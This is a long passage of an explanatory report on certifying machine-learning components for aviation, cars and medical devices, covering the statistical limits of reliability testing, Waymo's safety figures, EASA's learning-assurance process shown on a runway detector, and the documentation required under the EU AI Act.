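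A network that reads camera images has neither advantage. Even a grey image of 32 by 32 pixels, with 256 levels of brightness, has 256¹⁰²⁴ possible versions, or roughly 1 followed by 2,466 zeros. Most of them are meaningless noise, but nobody has a formula that picks out the ones showing a drone. There is also no older algorithm to supply the right answers, which is why engineers wanted a network. Cofer calls perception a strength of machine learning and also the hardest application to verify, because the networks are large and the requirements are difficult to write.

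*Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) analyses a camera system that reads airport signs and uses two dissimilar networks to try to reach level C. When its designers went through the DO-178C objectives, they found it practically infeasible to identify derived requirements, which arise from design choices, inside the networks. They had no relevant measure of how well the tests covered the low-level requirements. They also left structural coverage of the networks' source code out of the study because it would not have been representative. A second network may catch some of the first one's mistakes, but it does not provide the missing evidence about either network.

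So DO-178C starts to fit poorly at level C, and the fit worsens as the task becomes more complex. The joint aviation committee is writing a standard for learned components, ED-324/ARP6983, to fill this gap while keeping the surrounding system, software and hardware standards in place. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a research report in the US transport department's repository, also recommends new AI-specific standards and certification processes.

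### Sorting components in other industries

Makers of industrial machines face the same question under the heading of functional safety, the part of safety that depends on control systems working correctly. IEC 61508 is the basic standard there. In 2024 ISO and IEC published TR 5469, a technical report that sorts AI technology into three classes according to how far such standards can be applied to it:

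- Class I: engineers can develop and review the technology under existing functional-safety standards.
- Class II: the existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify the properties the technology needs and methods for achieving them.
- Class III: nobody yet knows a set of properties and methods that would reduce the risk sufficiently.

The report also assigns the AI a usage level, because the harm a poorly understood component can do depends on where it is used. At level A, the AI is part of the safety-related system in operation. At level B, engineers use it only during development. Each of these levels is split into 1 and 2, depending on whether the AI can make automated decisions about the function. At level C, the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for instance by making emergencies more frequent. At level D, it has no effect on the safety function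 because the designers have separated the two well enough.

TR 5469 gives information and sets no requirements. Its successor, TS 22440, is a technical specification, a kind of document that can contain requirements, and ISO and IEC have planned separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. Three components in a factory show how the 2024 scheme works:

| Component | Class | Usage level | Reason |
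|---|---|---|---|
| Small network that cuts a motor's power on the basis of two temperature readings, each with 1,024 possible values | I | A1 | Engineers can check all 1,048,576 pairs of readings and treat the network as a table |
| Camera network that stops a robot arm when a person comes near | II | A1 | Existing standards do not deal with training data, but engineers have methods for checking the data and testing robustness |
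| Language model that plans the arm's work, with a separate conventional circuit to protect people | III | C or D | No accepted methods cover the model; the level depends on whether its plans can make the protective circuit act more often |

The camera's classification is the most debatable. An assessor who thinks the available robustness tests reveal too little about real factories would move it to class III, and the factory would then need another way to stop the arm. The language model is the least understood of the three technologies but may be the easiest to accept, provided that the protective circuit works whatever plan the model produces.

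## Complexity and the limits of testing

If engineers can't understand a network by inspecting it, they could still try testing it until no reasonable doubt remains. Advocates of new standards assume that such thorough testing is impossible, usually because these systems are too complex. "Complex" can refer to the size of the network, which matters least for testing, to the number of input variables, or to the openness of the surroundings, meaning how many situations the system may meet that nobody anticipated.

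### Large networks on small domains

Suppose the factory network that cuts a motor's power based on two temperature readings has 100 million weights. One run then takes about 200 million multiplications and additions. A processor that does a trillion of these per second can work through all 1,048,576 pairs of readings in about three and a half minutes. The engineers would then know the frozen network's output for every possible input and could check each output against the rule for when the power should go off, even though they would understand the weights no better than before.

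The large network is easier to certify than a single-neuron network that looks for drones in greyscale pictures of 32 by 32 pixels. The single-neuron network has only 1,025 adjustable parameters, few enough to print on a few sheets of paper. But the number of possible pictures has more than 2,400 digits, and how often the network misses a drone depends on which of these pictures it receives in use.

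A short list of inputs doesn't guarantee a closed domain. A network that advises a driver on braking might take only three numbers: the car's speed, the speed of the car in front and the gap between them. With 200 possible values for each, engineers could check all eight million combinations in an afternoon. They still wouldn't know whether the advice was safe, because safe braking also depends on whether the road is icy, and the network has no input for that.

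In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock draw a similar contrast between driverless cars and curtain airbags. Engineers can define and recreate the conditions in which an airbag has to work, so they can test how fast it inflates across a range of temperatures and then crash a few cars in a laboratory. A driverless car has to deal with whatever turns up on the road, so its developers have to sample real driving and estimate a failure rate.

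### The rule of three

Suppose that a system fails at random moments, at a constant average rate of λ failures per hour. The chance that it runs for n hours without failing is e^(−λn). After a clean run of that length, we can ask how high λ could be before such a run would have been a stroke of luck. If luck means a chance of 5% or less, the highest believable rate is given by

e^(−λn) = 0.05

λ = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

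According to the statistical rule of three, if a system runs for n hours without failing, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n per hour. After 1,000 hours without a failure, that bound is about one failure per 333 hours. The same formula bounds a classifier's error rate if n is the number of randomly chosen test pictures and the classifier gets them all right.

To support a claim that it meets aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours, a system would have to run for three billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without such a failure. A thousand copies running in parallel would need about 340 years. If one failure occurs during the test, the required total rises to about 4.7 billion hours. These figures hold only if test conditions match those in service.

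### Attempts to shorten the test

Two papers from 1993 examined whether anything could close a gap this large. Both dealt with human-written software, years before anyone proposed putting deep networks on an airplane.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA used a slightly stricter requirement, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight. Ten copies of such a system would run for about 114,000 years, on average, before the first failure, and even 10,000 copies would run for 114 years.

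Developers normally fix each fault as they find it, so Butler and Finelli asked whether the trend of improvement could make up for the missing hours of testing. They took data from an experiment on six programs. In one, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to under 0.1% after the sixth. They extended each program's trend to the required failure rate and calculated how long it would take to find the last fault that had to be fixed to reach it. The results ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to be found early, and the rest take much longer to find because they rarely cause a failure. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reports the same pattern in a command-and-control system, where increasing the amount of testing nearly twelvefold improved reliability less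 than fourfold.

N-version programming, the majority vote between programs that Leveson criticised, looks promising only if the programs make mistakes independently. Suppose three versions run once a second and each is wrong once in a million runs. Butler and Finelli calculate that the system fails about once in 100 million hours if the mistakes are independent. If they are not, the probability of failure in one hour could be anything from zero to about 1%. In the best-known experiment, Leveson and John Knight ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared mistakes than would be expected if the mistakes were independent. Testing can't confirm independence either, because if two versions fail together once in ten million hours, a century of testing will probably reveal no joint failure. The same difficulty applies to the two networks in the runway-sign classifier.

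There is an exception, and it depends on how often the system receives an input. In Butler and Finelli's notation, the expected test time is

D = R × K × t / P

where R is the time needed to test one input, K the number of inputs per hour, t the length of the mission in hours and P the allowed probability of failure. With R at a tenth of a second and the same flight requirement, the results are:

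| Inputs to the system | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 10 per second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 per minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 per hour | 32 years |
| 1 per day | 1.3 years |
| 1 per month | 16 days |

A camera that takes ten pictures a second belongs in the top row. An emergency shutdown system that has to act once every few years would fall below the bottom row. Butler and Finelli call the table optimistic, because slow systems usually take longer to process an input and someone also has to determine the right answer for each input.

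Computers have become much faster since then. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their earlier paper and agreed that developers could now simulate very long tests. They thought the doubt would then be about the test equipment and the program that judges the answers. Developers of a neural network that processes camera images would also have to ask whether simulated fog looks like real fog.

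### How much prior evidence can help

Evaluators already know something about a system before they test it. Its developers may have a good record, or its design may be a small change to an old one. Littlewood and Strigini used Bayesian statistics, which combines an observer's earlier beliefs with the test results, to work out how much such knowledge adds.

They began with an observer who has almost no prior opinion. After t₀ hours without a failure, this person should put the chance of surviving another t hours at

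t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for a thousand hours without failure has an even chance of running for another thousand without failure. It must already have run for a billion hours without failure to have an even chance of running for a billion more.

With prior beliefs included, the formula becomes

((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))^a

where a and b describe what the observer thought before the test. Suppose the requirement is an even chance of surviving a million hours, and the budget allows a thousand hours of testing. One pair of values that just meets the requirement is a = 0.11 and b = 837. Putting t₀ = 0 into the formula gives the observer's opinion before the test began, which was a 46% chance of surviving the million hours. The thousand clean hours raised it to 50%. Prior evidence can therefore shorten the test a thousandfold, but only for someone who was nearly convinced already.

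A development method's record of success gives only limited confidence in its next product. If a method has produced n sufficiently reliable products in n attempts, and we knew nothing about it beforehand, the chance that the next product will also succeed is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten attempts, the next product still has a one in twelve chance of falling short. No method for building level A networks has a record yet, so the formula gives the first product a one in two chance of success. Littlewood and Strigini thought that combining a good record with a long test without failures would help, though not dramatically.

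These results support the premise that testing can't make up for unreadable designs, but they apply equally to readable ones. The DO-178 standard sets no numerical limit for software errors because its drafters trusted none of the methods for estimating them. Littlewood and Strigini took this to mean that "some other, insufficient method of certification will be adopted". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest level but also recognises how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way. Certification therefore has to rely on documented development work, part of which is missing for a neural network. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that there was still little hard evidence of how effective the recommended practices are.

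They also objected when readers took them to mean that no software could be trusted beyond a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. The limit depends on the system and on what evidence engineers can collect about it. British nuclear guidance of the early 1990s did set a fixed limit, telling plant designers never to assume that safety software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. By the rule of three, 30,000 demands without a failure would be enough to show that level of reliability, and a separate protection system can provide the rest of the safety.

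### From 275 million miles to 271 million

Demonstrating safety on the road takes much less testing than in aviation. Kalra and Paddock started from the American death rate in 2013, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, driverless cars would have to drive 3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or 275 million, miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

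That is the best case. To have an 80% chance of showing that cars with a death rate 20% below that of human drivers are safer, the fleet would need to drive 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years. Injuries are far more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so the same comparison for injuries would take 161 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before releasing the cars. At the time, Google's test fleet had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode.

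Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, says its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American metropolitan areas by the end of June 2026. In March the company said it was driving over 4 million miles a week, about ten times as many as the imaginary fleet. It could gather these miles while carrying passengers because American carmakers don't need federal type approval before they put a vehicle on the road.

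Waymo compares its crash rate with that of human drivers in the same counties. Its crash data come from the reports it must file with the federal road safety agency, and the human data come from police records and official estimates of miles driven. The comparison excludes freeways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, since busy districts have more crashes. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. The counts below are calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences, and the intervals are calculated from those counts, assuming the human rate is known exactly.

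| Outcome of the crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

Chance can't explain differences this large, so any serious objection has to concern the baseline. The injury figure includes a correction for the 32% of human injury crashes that are never reported to the police. That estimate is uncertain, but the reduction would still be about 74% without it. The other two rows have no such correction, which probably favours the human drivers. The count of serious crashes is less certain, because Waymo includes a crash only once it has a police report confirming the injury. Three missing reports would double the count, though the reduction would still be about 90%. The comparison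 also doesn't adjust for time of day, and the human average includes drunk drivers. Beating that average shows an improvement on current traffic, but it is easier than matching a sober, attentive driver.

An outside study, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), also found fewer crashes, though the reduction was smaller. It covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. The institute's researchers judged that an ordinary driver would have reported 64 of Waymo's crashes to the police. Their rate was 68% below the human rate, and the rate of injury crashes was 81% below. The researchers could not do the same analysis for other companies, which don't publish their mileage.

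Waymo does not report deaths separately, because it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result. Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million miles would be enough only if nobody had died in any of the crashes. But their figure of 11 billion miles assumes a small improvement over human drivers. If the fleet's true death rate is 80% below the national rate, 580 million miles would give about an 87% chance of showing that it is safer than human drivers. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo would reach that distance around the end of 2027, though this date is rough because the right benchmark for city streets may differ from the national rate.

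None of this is enough to show that a system meets aviation's limit. At 25 miles an hour, 271 million miles take about 11 million hours, and a perfect record over that time would support a claim of about 3 × 10⁻⁷ failures per hour. That is close to the US road death rate per hour of driving, but nearly 300 times the rate that aviation allows for a single catastrophic failure condition. Testing by use works for cars largely because human drivers set a low standard and society allows the testing on public roads.

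### New software and new cities

A common reply is that no such record exists for the car now on the road, because Waymo changes its software and adds cities while the statistics pool everything since the service began. Littlewood and Strigini's paper gives theoretical support for this objection. A repair can introduce a new fault, with no limit to how much worse it could be than the old one. A program's reliability also depends on its environment, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to use a figure from one environment to calculate the figure for another.

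We can test the first half of this by subtracting Waymo's earlier figures from its latest. The earlier figures covered 170.7 million miles up to December 2025, with 35 fewer serious crashes, 230 fewer airbag crashes and 544 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. Subtracting them leaves roughly the newest 100 million miles, including Atlanta, which the earlier figures left out. Over those miles, Waymo had about 64 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 361, a reduction of 82%, the same as before. The reduction in airbag crashes is about 79%. Human drivers would have had about 20 serious crashes, while Waymo's count did not rise, which by the rule of three implies a reduction of at least 85%. Late police reports could still change the result for serious crashes, but there is no sign that the newer software is worse.

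Six months may still cover many releases, and the average could conceal a bad one. If a release went to the whole fleet at once and drove no better than people do, it would cause about 15 injury crashes in its first week instead of the usual two or three, and the company would notice. Ruling out a human rate of serious crashes would take 14 million miles without one, or three and a half weeks of driving by the fleet. For deaths it would take well over a year, and by then the software would probably have changed again. The objection therefore holds for deaths but not for injuries, though even testing for injuries exposes people on the road to the risk.

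New cities follow the same pattern. Waymo (2026) included Atlanta in its analysis for the first time in June. According to the company's announcement, quoted in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026), Waymo had no serious crashes there, while human drivers would have had about 1.2 over the same distance. This is very weak evidence, since a fleet no better than human drivers would have a 30% chance of the same record. The injury crashes are more informative, because Waymo had 7 in Atlanta by the end of June, against the 56 expected of human drivers. Early results can also make a fleet look worse than it is. In Austin, where service had only just begun, IIHS found a crash rate 4% above the human one. After 21 million miles in the city, Waymo now reports 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had there, although the two figures measure different outcomes.

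However, Atlanta and Austin are fairly easy tests of a new environment. None of the five areas gets much snow, and the published comparison covers only surface streets. A company that wanted to drive in Minneapolis in winter could cite 271 million miles of experience, but hardly any of those miles would have tested its cameras on snow-covered roads.

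## Learning assurance: aviation's replacement for reading the design

Testing alone can't show that software meets aviation's failure limits, so approval depends on records of careful development. For a neural network, those records don't cover the weights, and European regulators therefore want records of the data, the training and the checks on the result. EASA calls this learning assurance. The second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, defines the term as planned and systematic work to show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The finished component must also meet its requirements, generalise to new inputs and withstand disturbances.

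Learning assurance came from a joint study by EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss start-up, according to Aviation Week's *EASA Teams On First Guidelines For Machine Learning In Aircraft*. EASA made it a requirement in April 2022, after receiving proposals to use trained networks in aircraft systems. EASA's *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022) is a special condition, an extra requirement for designs with novel features that the ordinary rules don't cover. It requires the company seeking approval to meet every applicable objective in the first issue of the concept paper. EASA named gaps in its rules for small airplanes concerning explainability and ethics, but none in the basic safety requirements. This suggests that the basic requirements can stay as they are while the means of compliance changes.

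### A boundary around the network

Engineers first have to decide where the machine learning part of the system begins and ends. The draft standard from SAE and EUROCAE calls this part the machine learning constituent. It consists of one or more models and the data processing they need in order to run, and assessors treat it as a single entity. EASA uses almost the same definition.

In a camera system that finds the runway during an approach, the constituent might contain code that crops and scales each picture, a network that marks the four corners of the runway, and code that converts those corners into a position. The camera and the autopilot stay outside the constituent, under the ordinary standards. The constituent has to include the hand-written code because errors in that code can make a good network fail. If the cropping code swaps red and blue, the network receives pictures unlike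 any in its training data, and an inspector who examined only the network would not find the cause of the failure.

Conventional projects follow a V-shaped process. Engineers work down from the requirements for the whole airplane to those for each part, build the parts, and then work back up through tests at each level. As Bezzecchi and colleagues explain, learning assurance adds another V, making a W. In the first V, engineers specify, train and verify the model. In the second, they turn it into software or hardware for the aircraft and verify it again. EASA's concept paper sets more than forty objectives for this process.

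### One runway detector from requirements to hardware

Suppose a company wants approval for the runway detector at level C. It first specifies the detector's requirements and its operational design domain, which gives a range for each relevant condition, such as distance from the runway, time of day, visibility and blur from vibration. EASA lets this domain be narrower than the conditions in which the airplane flies. The company may leave out snow, for example, but the constituent then needs to be able to detect when it is outside its domain. Specialists review the list of conditions for errors and omissions.

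Their review of the list matters more than almost any later step, because engineers check both the data and the tests against that list. If nobody thinks to include a closed runway marked with a large X, or a parallel taxiway that shines after rain, the later records will show no gap.

Next, the company has to state what data quality it needs, where each picture came from and how people labelled it. Accurate labelling is hard. From three nautical miles away, a runway 45 metres wide covers only about 14 pixels in a picture 2,000 pixels wide taken with a 60-degree lens, so a label that is one pixel off misplaces the runway's edge by about three metres.

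The company must also show that its data are complete and representative. One way to check completeness is to divide the operational design domain into boxes and count the pictures in each. Six conditions with five bands each make 5⁶, or 15,625, boxes. A collection of 200,000 pictures would average about 13 per box, and quite possibly have none in some of the rare ones. Data are representative if they contain each condition about as often as the airplane will encounter it. A collection can meet one requirement and fail the other. If haze with a low sun occurs in one approach in a thousand, a representative collection has only 200 pictures of it, perhaps too few to learn from.

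EASA admits that such counts are shallow for camera images, since nobody can list every background. MLEAP, a European research project on approving machine-learning applications, found that engineers have to assess completeness case by case, usually with a lot of expert judgement. So this evidence can reveal a gap in the conditions the company listed, but it can't show that the list captures what makes an image difficult.

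The company then divides the data into three sets. It uses the training set to adjust the weights, the validation set to compare versions during development and the test set to judge the result. For safety-related uses, EASA says the test set should share no data point with the other two. A camera that takes ten pictures a second records 900 of them during a 90-second approach, and neighbouring pictures are almost identical. If the company assigns these pictures to the sets at random, the test set can meet EASA's condition but still be full of near-copies of training pictures, which makes the test worthless. The company can avoid this by keeping all the pictures from each flight, or better still from each airport, in the same set.

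The company records the network's architecture, loss function, starting weights and settings, and how the loss changed during training. It also has to show that training is repeatable and that small changes, such as a few wrong labels or a different random start, don't produce a very different model. Reviewers can use these records to find a sloppy process, but the records are less useful for finding a poorly chosen goal. For example, a detector that is one pixel off in 999 pictures and 200 pixels off in the thousandth has an average error of about 1.2 pixels. If the loss is the average error, training will favor this detector over one that is always 1.5 pixels off, even though a pilot would prefer the second.

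Engineers start verifying the trained model by measuring its performance on the test set. They also test it on disturbed inputs, fog, snow, pictures from outside the operational design domain, and adversarial cases built to provoke mistakes. EASA considers formal verification promising but limited, for now, to small regions around individual inputs. It also asks for a mathematical bound on how much worse the model could do in service than in development, though it concedes that such bounds are often too loose to be useful for large networks.

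The applicant passes the measured performance on to the safety assessment of the whole system. This departs from DO-178C, which puts no number on software errors, and it makes the size of the test important. Suppose the test set covers 300 approaches, or 270,000 pictures, and the detector makes no dangerous mistake. If mistakes in different pictures were independent, the rule of three would bound the error rate at about one in 90,000 pictures. But a low sun can cause mistakes throughout an approach, so it is safer to count approaches, which gives a bound of one in 100. The limit for a failure with major effects is about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. If each flight lasts an hour and ends in one approach, the applicant would need 300,000 approaches without a dangerous mistake, unless other parts of the system catch some of the mistakes.

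After a disappointing test, the engineers go back to the data or the training, and EASA warns that repeating this process may invalidate the test set. Suppose the company trains twenty versions, each with a true rate of misplacing the runway of 1%, and tests them all on the same 10,000 pictures. If the versions' mistakes are unrelated, the best version will appear to have an error rate of about 0.8% through luck alone. An auditor therefore needs to know how many times the company has used the test set, which the final score doesn't show.

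The second V begins with implementation. Aircraft computers have limited memory and processing power, so engineers may round the weights. If they store each weight as one of 255 evenly spaced values between −1 and 1, a weight of 0.78 becomes 0.7795. Each change is tiny, but the detector adds up many products, so its estimate of where a runway corner lies may shift. When rounding affects the model's behaviour, EASA treats it as part of the learning process, and the company must assess the effect during that process. Existing standards cover most of the remaining software and hardware work, although EASA says that graphics processors will need separate guidance.

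Finally, the company repeats the test-set, stability and robustness tests on the model in its final form, and tests the whole constituent against its requirements. Delays can cause errors at this stage. An airplane approaching at 140 knots travels 14 metres in a fifth of a second, so a correct answer that arrives late gives a wrong position. EASA lists a difference between the cameras used in development and in service as a source of error. Engineers can't detect this difference by replaying stored pictures on the aircraft's computer, so they need new pictures from the camera the aircraft will carry.

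### The ceiling at level C

EASA's 2024 concept paper accepts models trained by supervised learning only up to level C. For unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in unlabelled data, the limit is level D. The paper does not accept models that keep learning in service. In conventional systems, designers can sometimes develop a part to a lower level if an independent part backs it up, but EASA does not allow this inside the constituent.

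The draft standard from SAE and EUROCAE, which covers only frozen, supervised models, also stops at level C. For air traffic control software, which has its own assurance scales, the draft goes one step higher than EASA would accept in 2024.

Whether the runway detector falls under the ceiling depends on how it is used. If it cross-checks a landing system that the pilots already trust, its failure might have only major effects, and level C would be enough. If it guides the airplane down through fog with no independent check, a wrong answer could destroy the airplane. The function would then be level A, and the same network with the same evidence would have no accepted route to approval. Learning assurance therefore does not cover the systems whose failure can kill, which are the main concern in the argument for new standards.

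EASA attributes the ceiling to its limited experience of such components in operation and to the lack of accepted ways to meet some of the hardest objectives at the strictest levels. Experience at level C will be of limited help. A million flight hours without a dangerous mistake would support a claimed rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is good enough for level C but 3,000 times the limit for a catastrophic failure. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee has not yet agreed on even initial guidance for levels A and B.

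### A standard a year behind schedule

The joint committee's standard, ED-324/ARP6983, is meant to turn these objectives into a method that authorities on both sides of the Atlantic can accept, but it was still a draft in early December 2026. SAE's first ballot on it closed in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments. That August, EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments from non-members as well as members.

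The target date has moved three times. In mid-2025, the committee's page on EUROCAE's website, *Artificial Intelligence*, gave the end of December 2025. The committee's slides from August 2025 gave June 2026, and EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gave the third quarter of 2026. EUROCAE now gives 31 December 2026, with a committee meeting planned for 7 December. Supporting information, worked examples and a study of reinforcement learning are due in June 2027.

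The year's delay to ED-324 causes trouble for EASA, whose own rules were supposed to draw on it, though such a delay is not alarming for a document that has to satisfy manufacturers and several authorities. The agency's first regulatory proposal, NPA 2025-07, which it presents as aviation's response to the European Union's AI Act, refers to the ED-324 draft. The proposal covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or work alongside them, including supervised and unsupervised learning, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA Publishes Its First Regulatory Proposal on Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2025).

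Comments on the proposal, which contains only the general framework, closed in March 2026. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026. It is meant to adapt the framework to particular fields such as aircraft design or air traffic control. In September 2026, Ryan still described this second proposal as forthcoming. The current phase of EASA's plan runs until 2027 (Waller, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*).

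In June 2026 EASA published a proposed third issue of the concept paper, extending the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (systems that reason with explicit rules) and operations in which the human may be remote or absent. Comments closed on 12 August, and EASA's present plan includes no further concept papers. The wider scope is useful to researchers, but it doesn't make the level C runway detector any easier to approve.

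EASA may not have approved a learned component under this framework yet. Bezzecchi and colleagues wrote in 2025 that several manufacturers had applied and that the first formal approvals were expected by the end of that year. In September 2026, EASA gave a conference of aviation authorities a summary of its recent AI work, which listed guidance, research and the proposed rules but no approved product.

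### Rules first or cases first

Bezzecchi and colleagues call the European approach "standards-first" and the American one "applications-first". EASA began publishing general objectives in 2021, before it had approved any product. The FAA started later. Its slides (FAA, 2024) say it appointed a chief scientific adviser for machine learning in June 2022, began writing its roadmap in May 2023 and released it in August 2024. The roadmap tells companies to use existing methods except where these clearly fall short, and to hold designers responsible rather than the AI. The details come from individual projects, such as Collins's cruise-level adviser, and a speaker quoted by Evans said the FAA wants industry to help "teach the regulator".

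The two routes differ less than these labels imply. EASA used a special condition, also a case-by-case instrument, for its first projects, and the FAA wants to rely on industry standards once they exist. *Technical Discipline*, an FAA web page on machine learning, also states that the safety of such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance".

Each route has a practical weakness. A company in Europe can read the objectives before it designs anything, but nobody knows how to meet some of them. The American route's agreed example, the cruise-level adviser, offers little guidance on cameras. A company that wants to sell in both markets may also have to prepare two sets of evidence. In June 2026 the two agencies announced regular leadership reviews of their certification pathways and of flight-deck automation (Ryan, 2026, *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals*).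 These reviews may help, but they do not yet give companies a common method.

### Judging the process or the model

The agencies disagree most sharply about the draft standard. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA thinks the draft puts too much weight on how developers make a model and too little on the model that goes into the aircraft. The FAA would rather have applicants set requirements for six characteristics and show that the deployed system meets them. The examples in the right-hand column apply the FAA's list to the runway detector.

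| Characteristic | Meaning | Runway detector |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely the output matches the right answers in the data | Distance between the marked corners and the labelled ones |
| Behaviour | The output both inside and outside the operational design domain | What the detector reports when snow covers the runway |
| Expected error | A statistical measure of the error in use | Average position error on new approaches |
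| Level of confidence | A statistical measure of how good the output is | Range within which the true position probably lies |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when the input is disturbed | Movement of the corners when there is a raindrop on the lens |
| Data completeness | Whether the data cover all valid inputs | Pictures for every combination of distance, light and weather |

The objection has merit because authorities trust the DO-178C process partly on the basis of decades of service experience with software developed under it. Learning assurance has no comparable record, so a company could meet every process objective and still have a bad detector.

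SAE and EUROCAE defended the committee's draft at an FAA meeting in August 2025. They pointed out that system requirements still govern the model's performance and that the process gets stricter when failure has worse effects. They also said that a deployed model is ordinary software, which is either correct or incorrect, and that safety in machine learning means performing at agreed thresholds with accepted errors. The last two statements are hard to reconcile. Engineers expect a runway detector to be wrong in a known fraction of pictures, so only the statement about thresholds describes it properly, and it can't be called correct or incorrect in the way a line of spoiler code can.

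The FAA still needs process evidence. An average error measured on 300 approaches is informative only if those approaches resemble the ones the airplane will fly and the engineers did not tune the detector on them. Both conditions depend on how the company collected, divided and used its data, which nobody can learn by examining the finished model. The FAA partly concedes this by including data completeness in its list, since that is a property of the data, not the model.

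Records of the training run deserve less weight. Once the company has frozen a model and tested it on good, untouched data, it matters little whether the loss fell smoothly or what the starting weights were. These records become useful when the company retrains the detector for an update, because an unstable process may produce a worse model. For a first approval at level C, an authority would learn more from checking how the company chose its test flights than from its training curves.

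Testing can't measure the error rate at level A, so the authority would have to trust the development process. The authority can't begin to build that trust in learning assurance until components developed this way are flying.

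## What must be documented, and how complete the records are

Under learning assurance, a company shows its records to an aviation authority. Hospitals, insurers and independent researchers also have to judge learned components, but they usually see only what the maker chooses to publish. They need four records, which cover the intended use, the data, the training run, and the tests and changes after release. For a network that checks chest X-rays for collapsed lungs, for example, each record contains information that the other three don't.

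### Four records for an X-ray reader

Suppose the network misses a collapsed lung in a newborn. Whether this counts as a fault depends on whether the maker offered the network for newborns. Testing can't settle that because it was the maker's decision, which belongs in the record of intended use and limits.

The data record covers where the X-rays came from, who labelled them and what is missing. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by putting a drain in the chest, and the drain is visible on an X-ray. Suppose that 80 of every 100 X-rays labelled "collapsed lung" show patients who already have a drain. A network that had learned only to spot drains would find 80% of the cases in a test set collected the same way, but none of the untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis. The test report would be accurate, but a reader could learn only from the data record that most of these X-rays were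 taken after treatment.

The record of the training run lists the code, settings, starting weights and versions tried, in enough detail for someone to repeat the run. As with the runway detector, this record matters most after retraining. For example, if a version trained on pictures from a new scanner misses more cases, the cause may be the new pictures or just a different random start. To find out, engineers have to repeat the old run and change one thing at a time.

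The last record covers tests and changes after release. If a hospital discovers in June that the network missed a patient in March, the hospital needs to know which version was running then and whether the published test results apply to it.

### Datasheets, model cards and the European technical file

Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed a format for the data record in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018). They borrowed the idea from electronics, where components come with a sheet describing how they perform and under what conditions. The people who assemble a dataset answer questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected, cleaned and labelled it, which uses it suits and who maintains it. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed a similar document for trained models. A model card gives the intended use, the training and test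 data, and the test results broken down by group, such as patients' age or make of scanner. Neither format covers the training run in much detail, and both are voluntary.

The European Union's AI Act requires such records for "high-risk" systems, a category that will normally include the X-ray reader. *Annex IV*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, lists what the maker's technical file must contain, including "datasheets".

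| Record | What Annex IV asks for | What it does not spell out |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use and limits | Purpose, instructions for use, expected accuracy, foreseeable unintended outcomes | How precisely the maker must define the purpose |
| Data | Origin, scope, selection, labelling and cleaning | Gaps in the data, which the Act covers in Article 10 |
| Training run | Development steps, design choices, what the system optimises, computing resources | Random starts and the number of versions tried |
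| Tests and changes | Measures of accuracy, signed and dated test reports, planned and actual changes, a monitoring plan | How many cases a test needs |

The training run receives the least detail. A maker could fill in every item without giving an engineer enough information to repeat it, but EASA expects applicants to show that training is repeatable.

The European Commission's *Article 11*, as amended, requires the maker to write the file before sale and keep it up to date. Smaller firms may use a simplified form. Hogan Lovells' *Technical documentation obligations for AI providers* adds that the maker must keep the file for ten years. The file is meant for national authorities and notified bodies, the independent organisations that assess products before sale. A hospital receives the instructions for use but may never see the rest of the file.

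What the maker writes about intended use can also affect whether a component counts as high-risk. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, narrows the term "safety component". Its preamble states that an AI system has a safety function if its maker intends it to prevent or reduce danger to people or property. Systems meant solely for convenience or better performance do not qualify. An assessor should therefore read the statement of purpose sceptically, even if it is short.

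### Fixed dates and unfinished standards

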